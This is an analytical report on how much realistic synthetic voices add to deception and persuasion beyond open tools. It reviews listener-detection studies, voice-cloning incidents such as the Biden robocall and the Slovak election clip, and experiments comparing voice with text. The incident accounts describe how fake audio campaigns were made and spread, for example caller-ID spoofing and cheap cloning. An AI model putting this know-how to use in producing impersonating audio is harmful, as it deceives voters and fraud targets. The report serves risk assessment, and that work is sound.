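For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service. In the first of two experiments, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices were synthetic. When a real clip was paired with a clone of the same speaker, the median listener judged them to be the same person 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not answering "same" to every pair.

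In the second experiment, 300 people heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They mistook 39% of the cloned voices for real ones and 33% of the real voices for AI. They did better than guessing, but not reliably enough to protect someone who receives a suspicious call.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found clones even harder to spot. Its three experiments, each with 50 British residents, used 40 human speakers, clones of those speakers and 40 generic voices that ElevenLabs generated from a requested age, gender and accent. Each voice read a single sentence. In the experiment with all three types, listeners judged 72% of the human voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices to be human. When listeners heard only humans and clones, the figures were 62% and 58%, a difference that was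 not statistically significant.

The two studies disagree about how close clones are to human speech, probably in large part because they prepared their clips differently. Lavan and colleagues supplied about four minutes of speech for each clone, while Barrington and colleagues used only two short prompts. Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every recording, including the human ones, and regenerated synthetic clips that had obvious faults. Barrington and colleagues kept the imperfections of ordinary speech, which helped their listeners. The six clips that every listener classified correctly were all real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um". Lavan's results therefore apply better to polished material such as a news bulletin, and Barrington's to a casual voice message.

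A larger study comes closer to comparing open tools with hosted ones. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game in which each clip was equally likely to be real or fake. The fakes came from 138 systems. Players correctly identified 61.3% of fakes from commercial services and 65.9% of fakes from systems that generate speech piece by piece, the way a language model generates words. Müller and Choong say this design dominates open-source speech. The commercial advantage was therefore 4.6 percentage points.

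That figure is approximate. It comes from comparing averages over two families of models, some of them several years old, while a competent operator would choose the best open model available. The choice of open tool matters, since players caught 76.8% of the fakes from another family that includes open models. Players were volunteers, and the game showed them difficult fakes more often than easy ones. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech.

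Practice seems to help listeners identify synthetic speech only slightly, if at all. Müller and Choong's players learned the right answer after each clip, but their accuracy rose only from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after fifteen. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but did not improve their ability to identify them.

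### The ceiling on realism

These results limit how much a more realistic voice can add to deception. If listeners already take a clone for a person as often as they take a real person for one, making it more realistic should fool few additional listeners. The remaining room for improvement is:

Headroom = share of real clips judged human − share of synthetic clips judged human

| Study and type of voice | Real clips judged human | Synthetic clips judged human | Headroom |
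|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues, ElevenLabs clones | 72% | 70% | 2 points |
| Lavan and colleagues, ElevenLabs generic voices | 72% | 39% | 33 points |
| Barrington and colleagues, ElevenLabs clones | 67% | 39% | 28 points |
| Müller and Choong, commercial services | 64% | 39% | 25 points |
| Müller and Choong, family that dominates open source | 64% | 34% | 30 points |

The ceiling argument is therefore strong for polished clones reading a short script and weaker elsewhere. Better technology could still help an invented witness with a generic voice, although the operator could clone an obscure volunteer instead. In Müller and Choong's results, a perfect voice would gain 30 points over the typical open one, but the commercial services gained only about 5. That 30-point headroom is the most that any future voice could add by sounding more human, so reporting it as the uplift from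 present frontier voices would overstate their effect.

These experiments probably overstate how much more real deception better voices could cause. Listeners knew that some voices were fake and were trying to spot them, whereas someone listening to the radio while cooking is less likely to wonder whether a voice is real. But a clone of a relative has to convince someone who knows the voice well, and most of these tests used voices the listeners didn't know.

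A voice clone can be only as convincing as a real recording, and people's trust in real recordings can also change. Müller and Choong compared their results with those of a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fakes had barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real recordings had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1% because players had become more suspicious of everything. If that suspicion extends beyond the game, even a perfect clone would now convince fewer people than it would have in 2021.

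Human performance is not an absolute limit on realism, because a synthetic voice could in principle sound more human than a real one. Researchers have found this effect with AI-generated faces. Lavan and colleagues tested for it in voices and did not find it overall, though listeners rated some individual clones as more real than the people they copied. Listeners also rated the generic synthetic voices as slightly more trustworthy than the human ones (57.9 against 53.8 on a 100-point scale), even though they usually recognised the generic voices as artificial. A voice may therefore gain a listener's trust without passing for human, so a limit on realism does not determine how tone affects opinion.

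Speech from open tools can be harder for software to detect. The detector in Müller and Choong's study caught 83.7% of clips from the text-to-speech family that dominates open source, and more than 90% of clips from commercial services. On a platform that scans audio, a commercial voice could therefore reach fewer people than an open one, even if it sounds slightly better to them.

### Where a gap may remain

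Some hosted services may support more languages than open tools, but others support fewer. Alibaba's leading hosted model supports 16 languages, fewer than half as many as ZONOS3-Mini. Open models also differ greatly from one another. Across all of Clark and colleagues' test sets, Qwen3-TTS had a word error rate of about 20%, largely because it officially supports only ten languages, while OmniVoice had less than 7%. An operator working in a less common language therefore has to choose a tool carefully. There is little evidence on whether a frontier voice would do better in such languages. Clark and colleagues compared their model with closed systems in only four major languages, and Artificial Analysis' blind votes cover ten languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Vietnamese but no African language apart from Arabic.

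Faults in a synthetic voice may be easier to hear in a long recording than in a single sentence. Barrington and colleagues' clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners were more accurate with longer ones. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, but the unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the researchers could not separate the effect of length from that of scripting. The Qwen team reports leading results on its own test of long speech, and Clark and colleagues trained their model on samples of up to ten minutes. None of the listener studies above compared an open voice with a frontier one over several minutes, the length that a fake radio programme or a long voice message would require.

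A frontier voice might also have a greater emotional range. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus accepts cues such as "[angry]" and "[giggles]", but its open relative Qwen3-TTS also takes written instructions about delivery, so the difference is in the quality of the result. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) includes open models and ElevenLabs' hosted ones, but its scores are not evidence that a voice affects what listeners believe. An operator who can act can also perform the emotion and use voice conversion to change the voice.

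A frontier product is most likely to have an advantage in conversation, because an open pipeline has to coordinate several models to handle an interruption. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 first on a test of how well models time their turns in conversation, according to posts listed by the site backlist. The test did not compare how well GPT-Realtime-2 and an open pipeline deceive or persuade people.

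The most certain advantage of hosted tools is ease of use. Zyphra's instructions for ZONOS3-Mini consist of about ten lines of code, which is easy for a programmer but an obstacle for someone who has never installed a software library. That obstacle is shrinking, because Mistral already lets people try Voxtral in its online studio and Zyphra's page links to a ready-made online notebook. With either kind of tool, somebody still needs to check the results, as Lavan and colleagues did when they discarded faulty clips.

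## Recorded clips that spread falsehoods or imitate people

A fake recording goes through six steps before it does any harm. Somebody writes a script, generates the voice and releases the clip. Other people then spread it, listeners decide whether to believe it, and officials or journalists try to correct it. A better speech model directly improves only the voice, and affects the later steps only if people respond differently to a better voice.

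### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in an imitation of President Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", although people who voted in the primary could still vote in November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, investigated, and its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) documents nearly every step.

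Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script himself. He included "malarkey", which he called Biden's signature catchphrase, because he thought it would get people's attention. A language model might have suggested the same word, but that would be uplift from text rather than speech.

At 8:57 on the Saturday morning, Kramer emailed the script to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. By 10:13 the magician had sent back two versions of the recording, made with ElevenLabs' commercial software. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. A frontier voice could therefore have saved Kramer at most $150 and about an hour, and an open tool would now save about as much. Frontier services also restrict the imitation of real people, so they might have been worse for this job than an open tool.

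Releasing the call took more planning, none of which depended on how the recording sounded. Kramer wanted a New Hampshire number to appear on voters' phones because people are more likely to answer a local call. He searched federal campaign filings and chose the number of a former state party chair who was leading an effort to write in Biden's name. He then gave a calling company a list of likely Democratic voters and told it to play the message to both people and answering machines.

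The FCC reported that the company placed 9,581 calls in about an hour. The state's attorney general gave a figure of up to 25,000, according to Engadget's *Phony AI Biden robocalls reached up to 25,000 voters*. That matches the number Kramer first discussed with the company. The FCC's figure is better evidence because the company confirmed it in response to a subpoena, but it counts calls rather than people who listened.

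Some recipients thought the call was real. One woman told the former party chair that President Biden had called her, and asked to be taken off the list. No public record shows how many people believed the message or stayed home because of it. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate, but he might have won by more without the call.

The $6 million fine is not evidence that the calls had an effect either, because the law required the FCC to show that Kramer intended to deceive voters, not that he succeeded. The FCC charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because the violation was serious. Lingo Telecom, which carried some of the calls, paid $1 million. Kramer also faced criminal charges, but a jury acquitted him in 2025.

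The attorney general's office responded quickly, telling voters by Monday morning to disregard the message, according to HuffPost's *Robocall Using Fake Joe Biden Voice Targets Democratic Voters*. The office said the voice appeared to be artificial. It also explained that people who voted in the primary could still vote in November, a correction that did not depend on who or what had produced the voice.

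HuffPost compared Kramer's call with one from 2020, in which the political operatives Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman falsely told tens of thousands of people that voting by mail could lead to harassment by police and debt collectors. The FCC fined them $5.1 million. They reached more telephones than Kramer's company did, without imitating a president. Biden's voice may have made Kramer's message more believable, but nobody compared its effect with that of an ordinary voice.

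### The recording before Slovakia's election

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss election fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. It began circulating on Telegram and reached more than 100,000 people, according to CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, put the audience in the tens of thousands and found that the clip also spread by chain email. The software used to make the clip and its cost remain unknown. The police closed their investigation because they could not trace the perpetrator, but a prosecutor ordered them to reopen it.

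The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* describes unnatural pauses in the recorded conversation, and Tódová thought the clip was half-baked. Yet friends told her that their college-educated colleagues believed it and were sharing it. A former judge and a former member of parliament shared it too. Audible faults did not stop the clip from spreading, though these anecdotes do not show what proportion of listeners believed it. A better voice might have convinced some of the people who noticed the pauses.

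Correcting the fake was harder in Slovakia than in New Hampshire. The news agency AFP quickly identified the recording as fake, but Slovak law prohibits campaigning for 48 hours before an election, which limited what the media and politicians could say. Vumetric's *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* (2023) also explains that Meta's policy on manipulated media at the time covered fake videos but not fake audio. The clip therefore benefited from being audio, but a recording by two human mimics would have had the same advantages.

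Robert Fico's party won the election although Šimečka had led in the polls. Some commentators called it the first election swung by deepfakes (convincing fakes of real people). *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* says the clip played a key role, but acknowledges that its analysis is speculative because data is lacking. That data would be hard to recover because the law also prohibits polling in the last 48 hours before the vote.

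A rough calculation makes the claim look unlikely. Fico's party finished about 148,000 votes ahead of Šimečka's. Each voter who switched from Šimečka's party to Fico's would have widened the gap by two votes, so the clip could account for the whole gap only if about 74,000 listeners switched. That is roughly three in four if 100,000 people heard it. The audience may have been larger, and the clip may have had a smaller effect, such as keeping some of Šimečka's supporters at home.

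*Beyond the deepfake hype*, an article that questions the popular account of the election, describes how politicians amplified misinformation. CEDMO also notes that politicians and disinformation campaigns had been claiming since the spring that the election could be manipulated. The clip seemed to prove what part of its audience already suspected.

### Impersonated officials

Some fake recordings can work without reaching many people. In May 2025 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned that people posing as senior US officials had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages to other officials and their contacts since April. The senders aimed to build trust before sending a link that could give them access to the recipient's accounts.

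In July, the Washington Post and the Associated Press reported on a State Department cable about someone imitating Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor had contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and left voice messages for at least two of them. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. Public reports did not identify the voice software or its cost.

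A more realistic voice could matter more in this kind of fraud than in a mass campaign, because one successful deception may be enough and the target may know the official's real voice. But the impostor also needs the target's contact details and a plausible reason for writing, which no speech model provides. The problem has continued, and in October 2026 the FBI warned that fraudsters were imitating candidates and campaigns, in some cases with AI voices, to steal donations and personal data, according to Help Net Security's *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (2026). The FBI said the realism of these fakes made the schemes harder to detect, but did not measure how much harder.

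A fake recording of Vice President JD Vance criticising Elon Musk was aimed at the public instead. People played it more than two million times on TikTok alone in March 2025, according to 404 Media's *Viral Audio of JD Vance Badmouthing Elon Musk Is Fake*, and Vance's office denied that it was real. For PolitiFact's *Why you should be skeptical of that leaked audio*, a computer scientist ran the recording through 20 detection programs. All of them rated it as likely fake, but 13 gave a lower probability than the other seven. He said that people had previously used background noise to confuse such programs. Listeners also expect a leaked recording to sound bad, so someone faking one gains little from studio-quality speech.

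Briceño (2026), in *This isn't leaked audio of Donald Trump talking about Epstein and Venezuela*, traced a fake recording on TikTok to Sora, a video generator from the frontier developer OpenAI. The case shows that a hosted service's restrictions do not stop every false clip, but not that Sora's speech was more convincing than an open tool's would have been.

### Audio in the 2026 midterms

During the 2026 US midterm campaign, Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican running for governor of Massachusetts, posted what sounded like a radio advertisement for the incumbent, Maura Healey. In it, a clone of Healey's voice blamed her own climate fees for the state's high electricity prices. New England Public Media's *AI campaign ad tests limits of 'deepfakes' in Massachusetts elections* (2026) reports that the advertisement did not disclose that it was AI-generated and that the voice had only "an almost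 imperceptible robotic tinge."

The Instagram caption said the clip was what one of Healey's advertisements might sound like "if she was honest", and the campaign called it a parody. Anyone who read the caption probably understood that, but someone who only heard the audio might not have. The state Democratic Party condemned the clip. The legislature was considering a bill to restrict political deepfakes, but the bill exempted satire and parody. The report did not say which tool the campaign used, what it cost or how many people heard the clip.

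A more widely heard recording from the midterms may not have been fake. In the 25-second clip, a voice identified as Jeremy Moss, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, says the entire purpose of his campaign is to ensure American support for Israel. Moss called the clip manipulated or fabricated. Goodwin (2026), in *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race*, reported that forensic specialists found no sign of AI generation or editing, although they could not confirm that the voice was his. In one advocacy group's post of the clip, the demonstrable falsehood was the written caption, which claimed that the speaker calls the United States Israel's "pawn". He does not say this in the recording.

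Moss won his primary by more than 26,000 votes, according to NOTUS's *Michigan Congressional Candidate Says Viral Clip of His Voice Is a 'Fabrication'* (2026). The post that drew 1.5 million views appeared three days after the vote, so his win does not show that the clip was harmless.

The case also illustrates the liar's dividend, in which a politician can more easily dismiss a real recording once people know that anyone can fake one. Better synthetic speech could strengthen that excuse even if no one makes a fake. Software is not a dependable way to settle such disputes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-generated audio, images or video, even when they had made it themselves.

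| Incident | Tool and cost | Reach | Response | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall, 2024 | ElevenLabs; $150 for the recording | 9,581 calls, or up to 25,000 by a higher estimate | Correction by the next morning; penalties of $6 million and $1 million | A few recipients took it as genuine; no measure of turnout |
| Slovak recording, 2023 | Unknown | Tens of thousands to more than 100,000 people | Quick fact-check; police investigation closed and reopened | Anecdotes of belief; no measure of votes |
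| Impersonated officials, 2025 | Unknown | At least five people in the Rubio case | FBI warning; State Department cable | An official said the Rubio attempts failed |
| Healey advertisement, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Condemnation by the state Democratic Party | None reported |

Claims about the wider effect of AI in the midterms rest mostly on opinion. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky congressman who lost his primary, said an AI-generated video contributed to his defeat and was "very effective on the Boomers" (Jenkins, *State AI deepfake laws face first big test in 2026 midterm elections*, 2026). Losing candidates have a reason to blame an opponent's tactics, but strategists and academics also said before the election that AI-generated advertisements appeared to work (The Straits Times, *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, 2026).

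After the election, however, analysts concluded that AI-generated advertisements had not swayed voters. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reported that campaigns and their supporters had spent at least $187 million on them, more than 90% of it in support of Republicans, many of whom lost. But a candidate can lose despite an effective advertisement, and campaigns that are already behind may be more willing to try something new. The spending also covered advertisements with pictures, so the effect of a voice can't be isolated from these figures.

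### Experiments on belief

The best-known experiment comparing the same false claims in different formats is *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* by Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025). It used a representative sample of 5,750 Americans and presented fabricated political scandals as video, audio or text headlines. Up to half of the participants found the fake videos credible, but the videos were no more credible than the same falsehoods in audio or text.

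This result weakens the case that speech adds much to a recorded lie. If people believe a headline as readily as they believe audio, more realistic audio is unlikely to increase belief much. However, the data predate current cloning services, and people may respond differently to a voice message from a friend than to a single item in a survey's artificial news feed. The study also did not compare one synthetic voice with another, and estimating frontier uplift requires that comparison.

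Barari, Lucas and Munger also asked participants to tell real videos from fake ones. Partisanship strongly affected how accurately people judged the real videos, but not the fakes. This result is consistent with the liar's dividend, since people may reject authentic footage for political reasons.

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 2,215 participants for *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*. People were better at identifying fabricated speeches when they could hear and see the speaker than when they only read a transcript, so an imperfect deepfake might deceive fewer people than its text alone. But participants found deepfakes with synthetic voices harder to identify than the same deepfakes with voice actors, so synthetic speech can imitate a person better than a voice actor does. As in the studies of voice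 clones, though, participants knew they were looking for fakes.

Crowd React Media played two short station announcements to 1,326 weekly radio listeners without telling them in advance whether the voice was synthetic. Half heard a professional voice actor and half heard an AI voice. According to Radio Ink's *Study* (2026), 59% of those who heard the actor and 55% of those who heard the AI thought the voice was human, and the two voices received similar credibility ratings. The announcements were about a gas-card giveaway and Mother's Day, so the result may not apply to a political accusation, which gives listeners more reason to doubt the speaker. Still, if replacing a professional with a synthetic voice doesn't measurably change credibility, replacing one good synthetic voice with another probably won't either.

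A fake might also influence people who know it is fake. Travis Ridout, who studies political advertising, told CBS News (*AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*, 2026) that the images in an AI-generated advertisement can stick in viewers' minds even if they know the images are not real. If the same applies to voices, realism matters even less, because a cruder clip could also leave an impression.

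### Does supply or the audience limit false audio?

The incidents mostly support the view that false audio was already cheap to make, and that its effect depends more on who shares it and who is ready to believe it than on how realistic it sounds. Kramer's recording cost $150. The Slovak clip had audible faults, but prominent people shared it with an audience that had been hearing claims of election rigging for months.

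Fake videos from the midterms fit the same pattern. IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026) reported that one video targeting the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico drew more than 850,000 views in its first 24 hours. Researchers link the network behind it to Russia. Three large accounts on X reposted the video about halfway through that period. A forensic expert called a similar video, aimed at the Ohio candidate Sherrod Brown, a "fairly low-tech fake".

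Reaching more people is also likely to add more than using a better voice. Judging by Müller and Choong's game, switching from a typical open voice to a commercial one would lead about 15% more listeners to mistake the speaker for a human (39% instead of 34%). The increase in listeners who believe a false claim would probably be smaller. If Kramer's company had placed all 25,000 of the calls he first discussed, the same recording would have reached 2.6 times as many telephones.

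The opposing argument is that better speech tools let more people make false audio. Hutiri and colleagues warn that the technical barriers to using speech generators are falling as the systems become more capable. Kramer had to find somebody who knew how to clone a voice, whereas someone with an easy enough app could do it alone. Supply can also grow quickly. Researchers found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated advertisements in 2024 and $187 million in the 2026 midterms, although that growth covers all kinds of AI content and reflects campaigns' demand as well as the tools' abilities.

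However, expected harm grows more slowly than the number of attempts, because clips compete for the same listeners and influential accounts. The extra attempts also count as uplift from frontier speech only if the people making them would not otherwise have found an open tool or a cheap commercial one.

Supply could also grow through clips in more languages. GZERO Media's *That robot sounds just like you* reported that OpenAI's Voice Engine could make a cloned voice speak other languages. The open model X-Voice can do this too. A foreign operator could use such a tool to make a politician appear to speak voters' language fluently, even if neither the operator nor the politician knows it.

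The Slovak recording shows that language was already a limited obstacle in 2023, since Slovak has only about five million native speakers. Open models now cover dozens of languages, so frontier speech would add most in the languages they still speak badly. An operator using one of those languages would still need a locally plausible script and someone trusted to share it. But in a country with few fact-checkers, a false clip could circulate much longer than the Biden call did before anyone corrected it.

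## What a voice adds to the same words

An experiment can compare the same message in different voices or in writing, a comparison the New Hampshire robocall lacked. Researchers randomly assign people to read the same words or hear them in a particular voice, then measure their opinions. Any difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the delivery.

It is hard to isolate the effect of a voice in recordings of real speakers, because someone who wants to sound urgent usually chooses urgent words too. Damann, Knox and Lucas developed a method for separating vocal style from words and applied it to American presidential campaign speeches. Faster speech and more varied intonation affected voters' perceptions more than a low pitch did, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Tone of Voice and Delivery Shape Presidential Campaigns*. But voters can think better of a candidate without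 agreeing with the candidate's argument.

### How a voice could change an opinion

A voice can reach people who would not read the same message. A driver can listen to it, and someone scrolling through a feed may stop for a voice after skipping several paragraphs. Most experiments don't measure this effect because they require participants to listen to or read whatever they receive.

Speech can also make its source seem more human, and people may give more weight to an argument when they sense a mind behind it. They may trust a voice because they enjoy listening to it. People often judge an option by how they feel about it instead of analysing it, and a warm or alarmed tone can influence that feeling. A speaker who sounds confident appears to believe the claim, which listeners may take as a sign that it is true.

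Speech also has disadvantages. At 150 words a minute, a 600-word argument takes four minutes to hear, and most adults can read it faster. A listener may never recover a missed figure or difficult sentence that a reader could go back to. An unnatural voice can distract from the argument or remind people that they are listening to a machine.

Only some of these effects depend on the quality of the voice. A driver can listen to a flat voice from an open tool as easily as to an expressive frontier one, so speech's advantage over text in reaching people does not favor frontier systems. Frontier speech is more likely to add persuasive power through confidence and emotion, which depend on how well the voice delivers the words.

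### Human speech compared with text

Experiments with job pitches show that even an untrained voice can make a better impression than text. In *The Sound of Intellect* (2015), people playing employers, and later professional recruiters, rated candidates as more competent, thoughtful and intelligent when they heard a pitch than when they read it, and were more interested in hiring them. The same thing happened when trained actors or untrained adults read written pitches aloud. Adding video to the audio made no difference.

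People judged someone they disagreed with as more human after hearing that person's views than after reading them, according to experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Hearing an Opinion Spoken Aloud Humanizes the Person Behind It*. In one experiment, participants heard or read people's explanations of whom they supported in the 2016 presidential election. Preliminary data suggested that the spoken messages were also more persuasive, even when the text was a transcript of the speech. The results were less consistent when the speaker and listener agreed.

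The most precise estimates come from a much larger study of video, *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021), which tested 72 messages on 7,609 Americans. One experiment used professionally made political advertisements, and the other used popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, participants watched the video, read a transcript that also described the important visual details, or received nothing. The results below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary.

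| Comparison | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened: video over transcript | +0.26 SD | +0.28 SD |
| Agreement with the message: video over transcript | +0.08 SD | +0.11 SD |
| Willingness to share: video over transcript | +0.08 SD | +0.08 SD |
| Agreement with the message: transcript over no message | +0.07 SD | +0.14 SD |

A gap of 0.1 SD is small. A randomly chosen viewer would agree with the message more than a randomly chosen reader about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the format made no difference.

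The belief question was about whether the event was real. For example, after a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, participants said whether they thought he had actually said it. Video made them noticeably more certain that he had, but only slightly more likely to agree with him. A recording could therefore help an impersonator convince people that a politician made a statement without much changing their views on the issue.

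This seems to conflict with Barari, Lucas and Munger, who found that invented scandals were about as credible in headlines as in video or audio. The results may differ because Wittenberg and colleagues used genuine clips, which had no faults for participants to notice. A transcript may also seem a less natural source of news than a headline. Wittenberg and colleagues called for tests with deepfakes.

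The video results give a rough idea of how much a voice might add to agreement. A video contains both speech and pictures, so if the pictures helped at all, the voice alone added less than about 0.1 SD. But pictures can also distract from an argument, in which case the voice alone could have added more. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, and the advantage may fade.

### Synthetic speech compared with text

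Synthetic voices do not reliably have the same advantage as human ones. *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues, 2024) describes a University of Amsterdam experiment in which 212 people interacted with a conversational agent that recommended a camera. The experiment compared a text agent, an agent with a standard synthetic voice, and one whose prosody followed what the user already knew. People normally adjust their prosody this way without thinking. For example, someone answering "Which camera should I buy?" stresses the name of the model, because the listener already knows the answer will be a camera.

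The agent with the adjusted prosody produced a more favourable attitude to the camera's brand than the text agent did. Users also found the voice more human-like and the recommendation more personal, and these two impressions statistically accounted for the difference. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the agent but not the impressions. People who liked the brand for some other reason may also have rated the agent higher.

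Voorveld and colleagues reported that the adjusted voice beat text, but not that it beat the standard voice. Even if the two voices performed about equally, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful difference between them. With roughly 70 people per agent, it could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more, several times the advantage of video over text in Wittenberg and colleagues' study.

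An earlier experiment from the same university was less favourable to speech. In *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022), 450 people used a text assistant, a voice assistant, or a voice assistant that also displayed the conversation on screen. They perceived the text assistant as more human-like than either voice assistant, and that impression was associated with a better attitude to the brand and a stronger intention to buy. Displaying the words did not remove text's advantage in human-likeness, so being unable to reread the conversation was not the only problem with the voice.

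In the same experiment, voice took more mental effort, and that extra effort was associated with greater awareness that the assistant was trying to persuade. The device may also matter. In *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo gave 180 people a recommendation through a smart speaker, a phone's voice assistant or on-screen text, and the smart-speaker group worried most about security.

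Voorveld and colleagues suggest that the camera and brand results may differ because synthetic speech has to reach a certain quality before people perceive it as more human-like. Reading could be better than listening below that threshold, while a voice could help above it. If so, frontier speech adds a lot only while open voices remain below the threshold. Both experiments predate the open models of 2026, so the poor result from 2022 is weak evidence of what those models can do.

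Sounding human may also matter less than these studies suggest. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read the same policy arguments, but some were told that an AI model wrote them, some that a human expert did, and some nothing about the author. The AI label did not make the arguments less persuasive. A robotic voice could still reduce persuasion more than a label, because people hear it throughout the message and it can make the words harder to follow.

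Recent trials have used much better voices, but they do not settle the question. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a 28-day trial that randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice for at least five minutes a day. These are almost the right comparisons, but the paper's outcome was whether people would choose AI or a human for emotional support, and the words varied between conversations. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) did measure opinion change in 616 people, but all of them had spoken conversations, so the trial cannot show what speech adds compared with text.

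### One voice compared with another

For someone who already has a synthetic voice and wants a more persuasive one, the right comparison is between the two voices, not between voice and text. The best evidence on the value of persuasive delivery comes from human speakers. In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) asked 24 people to read the same review of a television aloud twice, once normally and once in a way that might persuade someone to buy it. A small prize gave the speakers a reason to try. Each of 713 listeners then heard one recording.

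The persuasive readings raised the average attitude to the television from 5.01 to 5.17 on a seven-point scale, a gain of 0.15 SD that only just reached statistical significance. A second experiment, with 1,104 listeners and 49 speakers, found a gain of 0.18 SD. This second result makes chance a less likely explanation, although the experiments are not fully independent because the second reused the speakers from the first and added others.

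The gain appeared to come from how confident the speakers sounded. Listeners thought the speakers sounded more confident when they were trying to persuade, and little of the effect remained once Van Zant and Berger accounted for this. In those readings, speakers tended to talk louder and vary their volume more, and both changes made them sound more confident.

Persuasive delivery helped about as much when listeners were told that the speaker had a reason to persuade them as when they were not. In the first experiment, half the listeners learned that the manufacturer had paid the reviewer. In the second, some speakers began by saying that they wanted to convince the listener to buy the television. Both disclosures made people like the television less. The one in the second experiment lowered attitudes by 0.38 points, nearly twice the 0.20 points that persuasive delivery added.

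A synthetic voice might not get the full benefit. Listeners may treat a person's confident tone as a sign of conviction, but they have less reason to do so if they know software produced it. But the speakers were amateurs, so a professional or a very good model might achieve more.

The most relevant experiment on open tools is in *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making* (Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva, 2024). It used a standard commercial voice, Amazon Polly's Joey, which joins fragments of recorded speech, and two more expressive voices from the open-source program TorToiSe. In a preliminary test, 50 listeners found both open voices easier to understand and more enjoyable than Joey.

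Another 101 people chose between similar meals in four pairs. For 73 of them, Joey described one meal in each pair and an open voice described the other. The researchers swapped the voices between meals for different participants, so a dish's popularity could not explain the result. People tended to choose the meal that the open voice described, with a small-to-medium effect. Yet on average, they rated the voice lowest of seven possible influences on their choices, which included ingredients and familiarity.

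The experiment's main statistical test uses a sample size of 146, apparently because the researchers counted each of the 73 people twice, once for the meals they chose in the open voice and once for the others. That makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Joey spoke at only 100 words a minute, compared with 150 and 180 for the open voices, so speed may explain some of the preference. A snack choice is also much easier to influence than a political opinion. Dubiel and colleagues cite an earlier study by Do and colleagues in which people trusted a standard synthetic voice more than a more lifelike one.

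Still, the result shows that the commercial voice is not always the better one. An evaluator who compared Joey with an expressive frontier voice might have found the same preference and called it uplift, even though anyone could already have downloaded TorToiSe. TorToiSe generated speech slowly, which would have been a problem in a live call but not in a recorded clip.

### The speaker's gender and tone

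Changing who seems to be speaking can matter even when it has no effect on average. Earlier research found gender gaps in political persuasion, but men and women often differ in both voice and way of arguing, so the cause was hard to identify. For *The Sound of Persuasion*, researchers at Brigham Young University arranged telephone conversations between 4,300 people and AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. Every agent had the same prompt and a randomly assigned male- or female-sounding voice. The wording could still vary between calls because the agents replied to different people.

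The voice's gender had no overall effect on persuasion. With 4,300 participants, a simple comparison of the two groups could detect an average difference of about 0.09 SD, so this is good evidence that any overall difference was small. But female-sounding voices were less persuasive when the position they argued for clashed with gender stereotypes, as a call for higher military spending might. There was no similar drop for male-sounding voices.

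A campaign could exploit this by giving each argument the voice that suits it. Choosing the voice would help the campaign, but frontier speech would add almost nothing to that benefit, because open tools offer both male and female voices.

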